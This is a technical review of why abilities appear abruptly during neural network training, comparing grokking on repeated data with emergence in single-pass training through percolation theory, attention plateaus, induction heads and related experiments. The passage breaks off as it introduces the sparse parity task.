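To generate each sentence of the language, a program first uses a grammar to produce a pattern of parts of speech, expanding symbols at random. Every sentence is a subject phrase followed by a verb phrase. The verb phrase is a description 40% of the time, an action 40% of the time, and two verb phrases joined by a conjunction the remaining 20%. The program then fills the pattern with words, which are bare symbols such as "subj5" and "descriptor1496". Equivalent English sentences would be "the lawyer is tall" and "the man walked to the library".

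Rules called type constraints limit which words can go together. The language has 900 entities (subjects and objects) and 18,000 properties, divided equally among ten classes. For example, if one class is humans, a lawyer can be tall but cannot ring, because ringing is a property of telephones. Descriptive constraints determine which properties can describe an entity, and relative constraints determine which subjects and objects can go with a verb.

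With 900 entities and 18,000 properties, there are 16.2 million possible entity-property pairs. Only a tenth of them, 1.62 million, are valid, because the entity and the property must belong to the same class. Training uses a random 15% of the valid pairs, about 243,000. The rest never appear in training, but the network could infer that they are valid if it learned which words belong to which class.

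The network was a two-layer transformer that trained on 128 newly generated sentences per step for up to 100,000 steps. The weight decay was 0.0001, a ten-thousandth of the usual setting in grokking experiments. About 80% of the training was free generation, in which the network writes a sentence of its own. Unscrambling, in which it puts shuffled words back in order, and conditional generation, in which it writes a sentence containing given words, each made up about 10%.

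### Three transitions

| Step | Sentences seen | What the network starts to learn | Effect on the narrower tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 100 | 13,000 | grammar | more words in the right place when unscrambling |
| about 1,000 | 130,000 | relative constraints | sudden gains in unscrambling and conditional generation |
| about 10,000 | 1.3 million | descriptive constraints | gradual gains on sentences that describe an entity |

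The second transition is the clearest case of emergence. When the network's grammar first reached its best level, its accuracy on relative constraints rose from almost zero to almost 100%. The loss dropped at the same point, and performance on the two narrower tasks jumped shortly afterwards. Nearly all of those gains came from sentences about actions, which require only grammar and relative constraints. Accuracy on descriptive constraints stayed slightly above 10%, about what random guessing among the ten classes would give.

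The third transition has a different shape. After a long plateau, descriptive accuracy grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, reaching 30 to 35%. The growth began fairly suddenly but was gradual, so "nonlinear" describes it better than "discontinuous".

To test whether each transition depended on a particular structure in the data, Lubana and colleagues changed the number of descriptive properties. With more properties, the third transition came later, but the network learned grammar and relative constraints at the same time as before. This supports the third condition of their definition, since changing one structure delayed only the abilities that depend on it.

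### Pairs as edges of a graph

Lubana and colleagues explain the third transition with percolation theory, which studies how random connections join up into large clusters. They can be pictured here as edges in a graph with a dot for every entity and every property. When the network first sees a pair in a sentence, an edge joins the two dots. If the network has seen that a man can walk, that a man can be stoic and that a lawyer can walk, a path runs from lawyer to walk to man to stoic, even though the network has never seen a stoic lawyer. These pairs create no path from lawyer to ringing.

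In matrix form, the seen pairs are the 1s in a table D, with a row for each entity and a column for each property:

| | walk | stoic | ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| man | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| lawyer | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| telephone | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The product DDᵀD counts the paths of three edges, including those that retrace an edge. Its entry is 1 for the stoic lawyer and still 0 for the ringing lawyer. Multiplying again by DDᵀ counts longer paths.

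At first the graph consists of many small clusters. At a critical number of edges, a giant cluster forms that contains a sizeable share of all the dots. A short calculation gives the threshold. Let |E| be the number of entities, |K| the number of properties and p the probability that any given pair has an edge. An entity then has about p|K| properties, and each of those leads to about p|E| other entities, so one entity leads to about p²|E||K| others. If this number is below 1, the chain soon dies out. If it is above 1, the chain can keep growing. The threshold is therefore

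p_c = 1 / √(|E||K|)

and the number of edges at that point is p_c × |E||K| = √(|E||K|). With 16.2 million possible pairs, this is about 4,000 edges, or 0.025% of them. Dividing the words into ten separate classes does not change the total, since each class needs about 400 edges.

Lubana and colleagues propose that the network begins to generalise about which properties suit which entities when the giant cluster forms. New pairs arrive steadily during training, so this should happen at a step proportional to √(|E||K|).

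#### Testing the square root

Lubana and colleagues tested the prediction by varying the number of properties from 14,800 to 38,800. Over that range, the increase should delay the transition by a factor of about 1.6. Dividing the number of steps by √|K| aligned the turning points of the descriptive accuracy curves. The same exponent of 0.5 also worked with 1,800 entities and with two classes. But the number of properties varied by less than a factor of three, and they judged the alignment by eye. For one measure, the average probability given to a valid property, exponents from 0.5 to 1 looked plausible until they compared the curves more closely.

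For unscrambling descriptive sentences, the transition point was instead proportional to |K|^(3/2), so it came more than four times as late over the same range. A separate curve fit gave an exponent of 1.4, and with 1,800 entities the exponent was closer to 2. Lubana and colleagues have no explanation for this, but they suspect that the network needs extra time to learn an unscrambling circuit, and that this time depends on the complexity of the language.

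The theory also predicts only how the transition moves, not when it happens. Lubana and colleagues estimate that a quarter of the sentences describe an entity, so each batch provides about 32 pairs. The network would see 4,000 pairs by about step 130, but descriptive accuracy begins its steady growth only around step 10,000.

One possible reason is that the network must see a pair several times before it learns the connection. If it needs four sightings, a rough calculation puts the threshold near step 7,000, much closer to the observed transition. But the predicted exponent then rises from 0.5, which matched the observed scaling, to about 0.85, because four sightings of the same pair become rarer as the number of pairs grows.

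*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) generalizes the idea into a rule that a capability appears if and only if the graph of learned regularities percolates. The formal-language results do not support a rule this strong, because the giant cluster should have formed long before the ability appeared.

### Memorisation within a stream of fresh examples

Lubana and colleagues describe the third transition as a change "from a memorizing to a generalizing solution", even though every training sentence is new. Their argument depends on how accurate a network could be by memorising pairs alone. Guessing gives 10% accuracy, and memorisation adds at most the share of valid pairs that the network has memorised.

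If seeing a pair four times is enough to memorise it, they estimate that accuracy would be about 15% by step 10,000, and 20% at most. The accuracy they observed was consistent with this estimate. By the same reasoning, even memorising every pair used in training would raise accuracy to only 25%. The network later reached 30 to 35%, so it must have been accepting pairs it had never seen.

The problem with this argument is that the accuracy figure comes from sentences the network generates itself. A network that had memorised some pairs could generate sentences only about those pairs and score above the supposed limit without generalising.

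Lubana and colleagues also tested generalisation more directly. They compared the probabilities the network gave to sentences using only pairs from training and to sentences using any valid pairs, most of which it had never seen. The probabilities were only very slightly higher for the training pairs, so the network did generalise to new pairs. The small difference also means that the evidence for an earlier memorising phase is weak, since that evidence is mainly an accuracy slightly above chance that matches a rough estimate.

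Whether this is single-pass training depends on what counts as an example. Sentences almost never repeat, but the 243,000 training pairs do. At an estimated 32 pairs per batch, each pair has appeared about 1.3 times on average by step 10,000 and about 13 times by step 100,000. The true numbers may be two or three times higher, because the grammar allows several descriptions in one sentence. In the modular addition experiment of Nanda and colleagues, the network was trained on every pair in the training set about 10,000 times before it generalised. A stream of new sentences can therefore contain a finite set of facts to memorise, although each fact appears far less often than in a typical grokking experiment.

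### Plateaus with nothing to memorise

Other experiments produce a long plateau and then a sudden improvement without a small set of recurring facts. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained small transformers on lists of 16 numbers, each with 16 possible values, which allows about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ lists. The model has to copy the first number, then add each later number to the one before it, modulo 17. For example, a list that starts 3, 9, 12 gives an output that starts 3, 12, 4. Training used 256 new lists at every step and no weight decay.

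The network soon learned to copy the first number, but then the loss barely moved until it dropped suddenly. Training loss and test loss were almost identical throughout. During the plateau, the network tended to repeat the same output, and its internal representations of different positions became nearly parallel. Gopalani and Hu also found nearly parallel representations very early in the training of the Pythia and OLMo language models.

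The plateau was mostly due to attention, the part of a transformer that determines how much each position in a text draws on earlier positions. To add two neighbours, the network has to attend to those two numbers and ignore the rest. Gopalani and Hu defined a progress measure, the share of attention on the right positions. This share rose gradually from near 0 to near 0.8, starting well before the loss dropped.

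They also intervened in training, which gives stronger evidence than the timing alone. Multiplying the attention on the right positions by ten from the start made the network learn faster, while reducing it lengthened the plateau. Starting with attention weights from a fully trained network removed the plateau, but starting with trained versions of its other main components did not.

Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, explain mathematically why learning where to attend can take so long. In their simplest task, the input is a sequence of L vectors with d numbers each, and the correct output is a fixed linear function of the last vector. The network has to learn both the function and where to look. Let w measure how much of the function it has learned, and let a measure how much it favours the last vector over the others. Both start at zero, and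 at the beginning of training they change at the rates

dw/dt = k(1 + a) and da/dt = kw, where k = 1 / (L√d)

At first the network spreads its attention evenly, so the relevant vector makes up only 1/L of its input, and w grows slowly. The attention cannot improve until w has grown, because attending to the relevant vector doesn't help until the network can use it. After that, growth in each speeds up the other. The solution is w = sinh(kt) and a = cosh(kt) − 1. Both stay small for a time of about L√d and then grow exponentially. With 512 vectors of 64 numbers each, that time is about 4,100 units.

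In simulations of this simple model, the length of the plateau closely matched the formula. Ordinary two-layer transformers also showed a plateau and a sharp drop. Their plateau also grew with sequence length L and vector size d, but as L to the power 0.80 and d to the power 1.29, instead of about 1 and 0.5. The theory therefore describes the mechanism better than it predicts exactly when the drop occurs.

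This explanation does not require memorisation, weight decay or a fixed training set. The equations describe the average loss over all possible inputs, as if the network had unlimited data at every step. The plateau occurs because neither of two parts of the network can improve without the other.

The same mechanism may have contributed to the delay in the formal-language experiment. To choose a valid property, the network must attend to the entity it is describing. Lubana and colleagues recorded attention at several points in training and found that, in descriptive sentences, attention to the subject increased substantially only after about step 30,000. They did not intervene on attention, so they did not test whether this late increase contributed to the delay.

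### Induction heads in language models

Induction heads are the best-known natural example of emergence within a training run. A transformer layer has several attention heads, each of which directs attention separately. An induction head continues repeated patterns. If a text contains "Harriet Vane" and later "Harriet" again, the head attends to the word that followed the earlier "Harriet" and makes "Vane" more likely. Olsson and colleagues (2022) found in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that such heads form abruptly and early in the training of language models with at least two layers. They argued that these heads are mainly responsible for in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from the text given to a model without any change to its weights.

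Lubana and colleagues consider in-context learning emergent under their definition, because many tasks improve once a model learns that earlier text helps predict later text. It is less certain how much of this is due to induction heads, since Yin and Steinhardt (2025) attribute the ability to learn a task from a few examples to a different set of heads.

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, asked what determines when the heads form. They trained language models in a single pass over a billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English web text. To detect induction heads, they gave the models random sequences of tokens repeated twice, and measured how strongly each head attended to the token that had followed the current one the first time. The number of training steps before the heads formed was approximately

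T = 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

where B is the number of text passages in a batch and C is the number of tokens in each passage. With 16 passages of 1,024 tokens, the heads should form after about 2,800 steps, or 46 million tokens. The formula also fitted existing Pythia models, and model size made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion parameters. A graph with model size on the horizontal axis would therefore show no jump in this range, even though each model goes through one during training.

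The formula includes the batch size, so it also helps separate the effect of more data from the effect of more steps. Doubling the batch size would halve the number of steps if induction heads formed after a fixed amount of data, and would leave it unchanged if they formed after a fixed number of steps. The formula instead gives a 23% reduction in steps and a 55% increase in the data needed. "Data scaling" is therefore a slightly misleading name for this kind of emergence, since the number of updates matters too.

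Training on the same language with several batch sizes would directly test whether percolation or slow attention better describes the third transition. In the percolation model, the transition depends on how many pairs the network has seen, so doubling the batch size should halve the number of steps before it occurs. In the slow-attention equations of Zucchet and colleagues, which assume unlimited data, batch size has no effect on the number of steps. Lubana and colleagues used only batches of 128 sentences, so their results do not show which description is better.

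Induction heads do depend on repetition within each passage. Aoyama and colleagues found none when passages were 16 tokens or shorter, which leaves few repeated patterns. At a fixed passage length, increasing the number of passages that contained a repeated pair of tokens made the heads stronger but did not significantly change when they formed. As with the entity-property pairs, patterns can recur within a text even when the model trains on it only once.

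### Whether the metric creates the jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many reported jumps come from how researchers score the answers. If a model has to produce a five-digit number and gets each digit right independently with probability q, the whole answer is right with probability q⁵. As q rises steadily from 50% to 90%, the share of completely correct answers rises from 3% to 59%, with most of the increase near the end. Giving partial credit for each digit would show steady progress.

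Some of the experiments above show this effect. When Gopalani and Hu trained a network on a simpler task, repeating the first number of a list, accuracy had a short plateau but the loss did not. For induction heads, accuracy improves only when the model ranks the right token first, so a token could rise from 50,257th to second without changing accuracy. Aoyama and colleagues therefore also measured the token's average rank, which improved slightly earlier than accuracy, but still abruptly.

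The first of Lubana and colleagues' three replies to the objection is that sudden improvements also occur on continuous measures, such as mean squared error in the task of filling in missing entries of a matrix. Gopalani and Hu also observed sudden drops in the loss, which scoring with partial credit cannot remove.

In their second reply, Lubana and colleagues question whether the loss on each token falls smoothly as a power law, as the mathematical model used by Schaeffer and colleagues assumes. The average loss over many tokens does behave this way, but the loss on individual tokens often does not. They point out that a later paper by Schaeffer and others found discontinuous progress on individual tokens.

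The third reply is that a smooth measure can be a poor measure of the ability. If the correct sum is 21, averaging the errors in each digit gives 22 and 11 the same score, because each has one digit that is off by one, even though the total is off by 1 in the first case and by 10 in the second. This is a fair criticism of that measure, but it does not show that a better one would produce a jump.

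The replies show that scoring cannot explain every jump, though it may still explain many of the jumps in benchmark results across models of different sizes. In the formal-language experiment, the replies are most convincing for the transition near step 1,000, where the loss on each task fell abruptly and several measures improved together. The objection is more convincing for the transition near step 10,000, where the drop in loss was so small that Lubana and colleagues had to enlarge the graph to show it, and the accuracy gains that followed were gradual.

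## The argument that memorisation-based explanations do not carry over

Lubana and colleagues set aside the existing explanations of grokking in a few sentences. Written out, their argument has four steps:

1. In single-pass training, a network rarely sees the same example twice.
2. So there is no distinction between training data and test data.
3. The mechanistic explanations of grokking need a phase in which the network memorises its training data perfectly.
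4. So those explanations are unlikely to account for emergence in single-pass training.

The argument concerns explanations that include a phase of perfect memorisation. The two named are the training phases described by Nanda and colleagues and the slow-representation theory of Liu and colleagues. The central part of the claim about training and test data is mathematically exact. Whether the other claims hold depends on what counts as an example and which part of an explanation is meant.

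### Why the next example works as a test

Let θ be the network's current weights, x the next example and ℓ(θ, x) the loss on it. Let L(θ) be the expected loss on a new example from the same source, which is what an unlimited test set would measure. The weights depend on their random starting values and on the examples used so far. If x is independent of all of these, then knowing θ gives no information about which x will arrive, so

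E[ℓ(θ, x) | θ] = L(θ)

The expected loss on the next training example therefore equals the expected test loss. This holds at every step, for any architecture, optimiser or weight decay, and the same is true of accuracy. The loss or accuracy on a given batch will differ from its expected value by chance, and the difference shrinks as the batch grows.

Grokking can be defined as a delay between the time training accuracy passes 90% and the time test accuracy does. In single-pass training, if training accuracy is measured on each new batch before the update, both pass 90% at the same time, apart from noise. Under this definition, no single-pass run measured this way can grok, whatever happens inside the network.

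The equation shows that the two curves agree, but not that the network has learned a rule. Suppose a network draws sums at random from the 9,409 in the table for addition modulo 97 and memorises each answer perfectly. After 9,409 draws it has seen about 63% of the sums, because some have come up more than once. It will correctly answer about 63% of the sums in both the next batch and a test set drawn in the same way, without being able to add. Only a test set restricted to sums it has never seen would show that it can't add. This problem disappears when the source is so large that repeats almost never occur.

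### Examples the network has already used

The proof covers only the next example. Once the network has trained on x, its weights depend on x, and the loss on x can be lower than the loss on new examples.

A short calculation shows that this happens immediately. Suppose one step of plain gradient descent uses a single example. Let g be the gradient of the loss on that example and G the average gradient over the whole source. With a small learning rate η, the step lowers the loss on the example by about η|g|², and lowers the expected loss on a new one by about η g·G. Averaged over all the examples that might have been drawn, the generalisation gap after the step is

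gap ≈ η(E|g|² − |G|²)

The term in brackets is the variance of the gradient across examples. It is never negative, and it is zero only if every example gives the same gradient. With a batch of B examples, the gap is B times smaller. The usual training curve does not show this gap, because it records the loss on each batch before the update.

Later updates could erase the gap, so whether it lasts has to be measured. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, trained language models and then measured each finished model's loss on its training batches, in their original order. Even in experiments that repeated no data, the loss was lower on batches from some parts of training than from others, and on early batches it was about as high as on unseen text.

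The re-evaluated loss can move in the opposite direction to the usual curve. In one experiment, the learning rate fell to a hundredth of its peak after 70% of training. The usual curve then dropped steadily, but the finished model had its lowest loss on batches from before the change.

Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, also computed training loss by running finished models on their training data. In billion-parameter models, the gap between training and validation loss shrank steadily as weight decay increased. By contrast, *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* (2023) reports a gap close to zero in one-pass training, even without weight decay. If that training loss comes from the usual training curve, the proof guarantees this result, so it is not evidence against memorisation.

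Single-pass training can therefore produce some memorisation, although none of these measurements shows the nearly perfect fit that precedes grokking. Tracking the loss on examples the network has already used, as these measurements do, could reveal a delay that the usual curve cannot show. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) claims to find such delays in nearly single-pass training, at different times for different groups of data.

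### Fresh examples with old contents

Whether a network sees an example twice depends on how different two examples must be to count as distinct. Web text contains many near-copies, such as software licences and news stories that appear on several sites. If one document in a million is a version of the same licence, a run over a billion documents will include about a thousand versions, perhaps with different names and dates.

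The proof still applies if the documents arrive in random order. But a model that has memorised the licence will also do well on the copies in an ordinary test set, so memorisation will look like generalisation. If the experimenter removes every near-copy of a training document from the test set, the test loss will be higher than the loss on incoming batches, so the distinction between training and test data returns even though no document has appeared twice.

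The recurring pairs in the formal language raise the same problem, because the valid pairs left out of training form a natural test set, whatever sentences they appear in. Lubana and colleagues describe a memorising phase in that experiment. This fits awkwardly with their argument but does not contradict it, because the memorisation was far from perfect. Their accuracy estimate for that phase implies that the network had memorised only about a third of the training pairs.

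Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, analyse a cleaner case. Their documents come from a finite set of topics, each a fixed list of word probabilities. A program writes each document by picking a topic at random and drawing every word independently from that topic's list, so the topics recur even though the documents are new.

A model can predict the next word in two ways. It can count how often each word has appeared so far in the document, which works for any topic. If the vocabulary has K words and word a has appeared C times among the first t words, the best estimate of its probability for an unknown topic is (C + 1)/(t + K). Alternatively, the model can learn the word probabilities of all the training topics and work out which topic it is reading. This second method is more accurate for those topics but fails on new ones.

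For an ideal learner with N documents of T words each, drawn from D topics, the extra loss from not yet knowing the topics exactly is about

D(K − 1) / 2NT

With 512 topics, 32 words and documents of 128 words, the extra loss is about 0.5 after 128 documents and 0.005 after 12,800. The amount of data the simpler method needs does not depend on the number of topics, so with many topics the model learns it first. In a transformer trained on this task, the loss at first fell on both old and new topics. With more documents, it kept falling on old topics but rose on new ones, as in overfitting.

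A test set of new documents about the old topics would show only steady improvement. The specialised model has memorised the topics but not the documents, since what it has learned extends to new documents. The general method also comes first, which is the reverse of grokking. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) attributes this order to a trade-off between simplicity, which matters most early in training, and training loss, which is lower for the memorising solution and matters more later.

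### Which parts of the explanations need repeated data

Explanations of grokking have several parts, and only some of them depend on a fixed training set.

| Part of the explanation | Needs repeated data? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect fit before generalisation | yes | the network must return to the same examples until it fits them all |
| Cleanup by weight decay | yes, as the cause of the jump | repetition maintains the memorised answers until the general circuit can replace them |
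| Critical dataset size | yes | it compares two solutions for a fixed set of examples |
| Slow representations, fast decoder | partly | the two speeds can differ in any training, but the derivation assumes zero training loss |
| Gradual circuit formation | no | any examples that follow the rule can strengthen the circuit |
| Restricted loss | no | researchers can compute it on any examples |
| Excluded loss | yes, as a sign of memorisation | it shows how well the network does on its training examples without the circuit |

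In the experiments of Nanda and colleagues, every training pair contributed to the gradient at every step, which kept weight decay from erasing the memorised answers. In a stream without repeats, nothing specifically maintains an answer after its one appearance. At their settings, weight decay alone would shrink the answer's stored trace to 37% of its initial size after 1,000 steps and to less than 1% after 5,000. This would happen whether or not a general circuit had formed, so no large store of memorised answers would be left to remove later.

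In the formal-language experiment, cleanup by weight decay is unlikely to have caused the third transition, even if the network had memorised many pairs by then. The weight decay was 0.0001, and the runs lasted at most 100,000 steps. At a learning rate of 0.001, a common setting, decay would shrink the weights by only about 1% over that time.

Weight decay also seems to have a different role in single-pass training. *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* found that it slightly lowered the final training loss of a language model with 124 million parameters. Smaller weights make each update relatively larger, which has the same effect as a higher learning rate. A run without weight decay had the same loss curve throughout once its learning rate was adjusted to compensate. (This worked only with high-precision arithmetic.)

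*Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found no benefit from weight decay in a single pass over 96 billion tokens, and models learned faster without it. Weight decay did improve the final results when diffusion language models, which generate text differently from ordinary language models, were trained for 96 passes over one billion tokens. The two papers differ on whether weight decay helps in a single pass, but explaining either single-pass result doesn't require the removal of memorised answers.

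The critical dataset size has a rough counterpart in a stream. In the invented example used earlier for circuit efficiency, memorising began to require larger weights than the rule at 1,200 examples. A stream with batches of 512 passes that number on its third step. After that, a network that memorised every answer would need ever larger weights, while the rule would need no more than before. The rule still has the advantage, but this no longer separates runs that eventually generalise from runs that never do.

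Gradual circuit formation carries over most easily. In Gopalani and Hu's running-sum task, for instance, the progress measure is the share of attention on the right positions, which involves no memorised examples. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, describes similar early signs in language models, but warns that nobody has shown that the numerical results of grokking experiments apply directly to large-scale pretraining.

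*Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) presents a theory in which a network must fit the data using nearly fixed internal features before the gradient carries enough information to improve those features. If this is right, memorisation helps to build the general circuit as well as delaying its effect.

But the first stage is necessary in the theory because it produces a useful gradient, and a network might get such a gradient without memorising particular examples. In the attention model of Zucchet and colleagues, the network also has to learn part of the answer before its attention can improve, and it learns this from unlimited fresh data.

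*Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* describes a linear network that can plateau with or without a gap between training and test error. The network is too simple to memorise its noisy training examples. Training and test error stay close together when data is plentiful. When data is sparse, test error stays well above training error during a plateau, until both fall abruptly as the network learns a second pattern in the data. During this plateau the network has learned only some of the patterns, although it looks as if it has memorised the training examples.

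### One competition between circuits

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) take the opposite position to Lubana and colleagues. In *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, they extend the circuit-efficiency theory to networks of different sizes and argue that competition between memorising and generalising circuits explains all three phenomena.

Their framework relies on two measurements of small transformers learning addition modulo 113. Larger networks could memorise more random answers, and they needed fewer examples to generalise. A network with a hidden size of 64 (the number of values it uses to represent each symbol) reached nearly perfect validation accuracy with 3,000 examples, while one with a hidden size of 32 needed 4,000. As networks grow, memorisation capacity therefore rises and the critical dataset size falls. The two curves cross, which creates four zones:

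| Zone | Size of the training set | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Progression | above memorisation capacity | the network memorises some examples, then training and validation accuracy rise together |
| Ungrokking | below both capacity and critical size | the network memorises everything and does not generalise |
| Grokking | above critical size, below capacity | the network memorises everything, then generalises |
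| Semi-grokking | close to critical size | the network memorises everything, then partly generalises |

(Varma and colleagues used "ungrokking" for something narrower, the loss of generalisation in a network that already had it.)

The zones also explain double descent. With 2,600 training examples, validation accuracy first rose with model size, because small networks could not memorise all the examples. It fell to zero at hidden sizes between 24 and 40, where networks could memorise the whole set but did not generalise, and then rose again in larger networks. With 4,000 or 5,000 examples, the fall disappeared. Huang and colleagues predicted that a harder rule would make the fall more pronounced, and confirmed this with (a + b)² modulo 113.

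Progression is the zone most relevant to single-pass training, because a long enough data stream would exceed the memorisation capacity of any fixed-size network. A network in this zone cannot lower its training loss much further by memorising, so it has to learn the rule. Its weights grow as it generalises, whereas in the grokking zone they shrink.

For example, addition modulo a prime near 100,000 might need a network with about 26 million parameters, mostly to represent the symbols. By Song and Ye's estimate of 0.785 bits per parameter, the network could store about 1.2 million answers. With batches of 512, the stream would supply that many in about 2,400 steps. On this account, a network in a long single-pass run would generalise because it receives more data than it can store, without a phase of perfect memorisation. Circuits could still compete, but not in the way they do in grokking.

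To reproduce emergence, Huang and colleagues trained networks simultaneously on ordinary modular addition, with 3,000 examples, and on subtraction with 3,000 to 6,000 random answers, which a network could only memorise. The networks ranged from one layer with a hidden size of 64 to eight layers with a hidden size of 1,024. Validation accuracy on addition stayed close to zero until the networks were about 1,570 times larger than addition alone required.

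Huang and colleagues argue that small networks need all their capacity to memorise the random answers, while large ones have enough left to learn the rule. In support of this, they found that splitting one component of the network into separate parts for the two tasks let much smaller networks learn to add. But the number of random answers made little difference to the size at which addition appeared. If capacity were the limit, doubling the number of random answers should require a larger network, though the tested sizes may have been too far apart to show this.

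This experiment varies model size, so it does not test emergence under data scaling. The training sets were also fixed and had at most 9,000 examples (about 18 batches of 512), so training must have repeated them many times. A single-pass version would need a different memorisation task. Learning a random answer helps only if the same question comes up again, so random subtraction would compete with addition only if its questions recurred, as the pairs do in the formal language.

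### Grokking as a delayed phase change

Nanda and Lieberum (2022) give a different reason to connect the two phenomena. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, an online article that was an early version of the work by Nanda and colleagues, they argue that grokking is "really about phase changes". They use the term more loosely than physicists do, to mean a loss curve that stays high or falls slowly, drops rapidly and then levels off.

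On their account, grokking has three ingredients: a task that produces a phase change even with unlimited data, a limited training set, and regularisation such as weight decay that slightly favours the general solution. The abrupt improvement comes from the task. Limited data lets the network reach a memorising solution first, and regularisation later moves it to the general one. They report phase changes in four small tasks with plentiful data, and grokking in the same tasks when they use less data and add weight decay.

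One proposed explanation for phase changes is that circuits have parts that are useful only together. An induction head, for example, works with an earlier head that records which token came before each position. As in the attention model of Zucchet and colleagues, neither part can improve much until the other does, so learning starts slowly and then accelerates. Memorising an answer needs less coordination between parts, so it happens sooner.

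This leaves open how the first useful version of either part appears. Nanda and Lieberum think it more likely that the untrained network already contains weak versions of both parts, which training then strengthens, than that each part evolves separately because it is useful by itself. They argue that separate evolution cannot be the whole explanation, because the circuit also formed in a task with random tokens, where the previous token alone does not help predict the next. They call their own explanation speculative, and say they have reduced their confusion about grokking to confusion about phase changes.

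In the online discussion *Grokking, memorization, and generalization*, the researchers Kaarel and Dmitry also separate the question of why generalisation sometimes comes after memorisation from the question of why it comes abruptly. They note that the second question applies equally to single-pass training. Dmitry, who studied modular-addition networks with the researcher Nina Rimsky, reports that in most of them rapid generalisation came long before training accuracy passed 50%. Most of those networks did not grok under the definition based on a delay, but some researchers call any sudden generalisation grokking, so the dispute is partly about what the word means.

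If Nanda and Lieberum are right, Lubana and colleagues are justified in rejecting memorisation as the cause of abrupt improvement in a stream of fresh data, but not in setting aside everything learned from grokking, because the same account of how circuits form could explain the jump in both kinds of training. In a later review of the article, Nanda is more cautious about how far this goes. He calls grokking a fragile state that requires a particular amount of data and a lot of repetition, and says that treating it as a key to how language models learn can be misleading. He thinks it gives some hints that individual circuits form suddenly, but says much more evidence from real models is needed.

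## The same tasks trained on fresh and on repeated data

If abrupt improvement comes from the way circuits form, as Nanda and Lieberum suggest, it should occur whether or not training examples repeat. The long delay between fitting the training data and generalising should occur only with repeated examples. Researchers can test both predictions by training the same kind of network on the same task, once with fresh data and once with repeated data.

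### Measurements that separate the two

Three measurements help to tell grokking from emergence in single-pass training:

| Measurement | Grokking | Emergence in single-pass training |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on used and unused examples at the same step | a large gap opens, then closes at the jump | little or no gap |
| Removing weight decay | the jump usually comes much later or not at all | the jump can still occur |
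| Changing the number of distinct examples, with everything else fixed | the delay grows as the number falls, until the network only memorises | no delay while repeats are rare |

In single-pass training, the first measurement requires testing the network on examples it has already trained on, because the usual training curve cannot show a gap.

Removing weight decay gives weaker evidence. Power and colleagues saw grokking without it in a run of a million steps, so a jump that still happens without weight decay could be grokking. Gopalani and Hu trained running-sum networks on fresh lists without weight decay, and their results are clearer because the training and test losses also stayed close together.

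The most direct test is to draw every batch from a pool of distinct examples and vary the size of the pool, while keeping the network, batch size and number of steps the same. Training repeats examples when the pool is small, and is very close to single-pass when the pool is much larger than the total number of examples drawn.

### Three tasks trained both ways

Nanda and colleagues trained small transformers on three tasks, once with new random examples at every step and once with a small fixed set. In five-digit addition, the network adds two random five-digit numbers. In the repeated-subsequence task, it reads a random sequence in which one stretch, such as 8 3 1 9, occurs twice, and predicts the second occurrence. In the skip-trigram task, it reads a sequence of numbers from 0 to 19, only one of which is 10 or more, and outputs that number.

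| Task | Network | With fresh examples | With a fixed set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-digit addition | one layer | several abrupt drops in loss | grokking with 700 examples |
| Repeated subsequence | two layers, attention only | one sharp drop | grokking with 512 examples |
| Skip trigram | one layer, attention only | one sharp drop | grokking with 512 examples |

Training and test loss fell together in all three tasks with fresh examples, but with the fixed sets a wide gap opened between them before the test loss dropped. The other settings, including the strong weight decay, were the same as in the modular addition experiment, so weight decay alone does not produce the delay.

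The two losses agree on fresh data, as expected, because examples almost never repeat. For instance, there are about ten billion pairs of five-digit numbers. The losses still drop abruptly, which is more informative because it shows that a network can improve suddenly on these tasks without first fitting a fixed training set.

The addition task also shows how an average can hide such drops. The answer has six digits, and the loss on each digit has its own sudden drop. The drop for the first digit begins around step 150. The drop for the second comes around step 270, but it is not visible in the average loss because it overlaps with the end of the first.

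Nanda and colleagues conclude that restricting the data is "necessary and sufficient" for grokking on the repeated-subsequence and skip-trigram tasks. The runs support a narrower conclusion, since they compare fresh data with only one fixed set for each task. Restricting the data is not always sufficient, because in modular addition, networks trained on 10% of the pairs memorised them but did not generalise within the time allowed.

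The number of examples is also a poor guide to how restricted the data are. The 700 sums are less than a ten-millionth of all the possible ones, whereas modular addition needed thousands of examples and a large share of its table. Ordinary addition works column by column, and each column has only 100 possible pairs of digits. In 700 random sums, each pair appears in each column about seven times, so the set contains nearly everything a network needs to learn the rule.

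*Grokking Explained* (2025) supports this distinction between the number of examples and what they cover, using artificial datasets in which each class is made up of subclasses. Grokking was stronger with fewer training examples, but it also occurred with 4,000 and 5,000 examples when the training and test sets had very different mixtures of subclasses. When the training set left out some subclasses completely, the networks did not grok. Putting back 20% of the missing subclass examples, while keeping the total number the same, let them grok within the same number of epochs.

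These results also limit what the first measurement in the table can show. If the test set has a different mixture from the training data, training and test performance could differ even when every training example is new, and this gap might be mistaken for memorisation.

### Sparse parity: little information, much computation

Researchers have studied sparse parity, a simpler task, on both fresh and repeated data, using experiments and mathematical theory. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) describes the task as a light bulb with n switches, only k of which have any effect. Flipping any one of those k switches turns the bulb on or off. The learner sees random settings of all n switches and the resulting state of the bulb, and has to predict the state for new settings.

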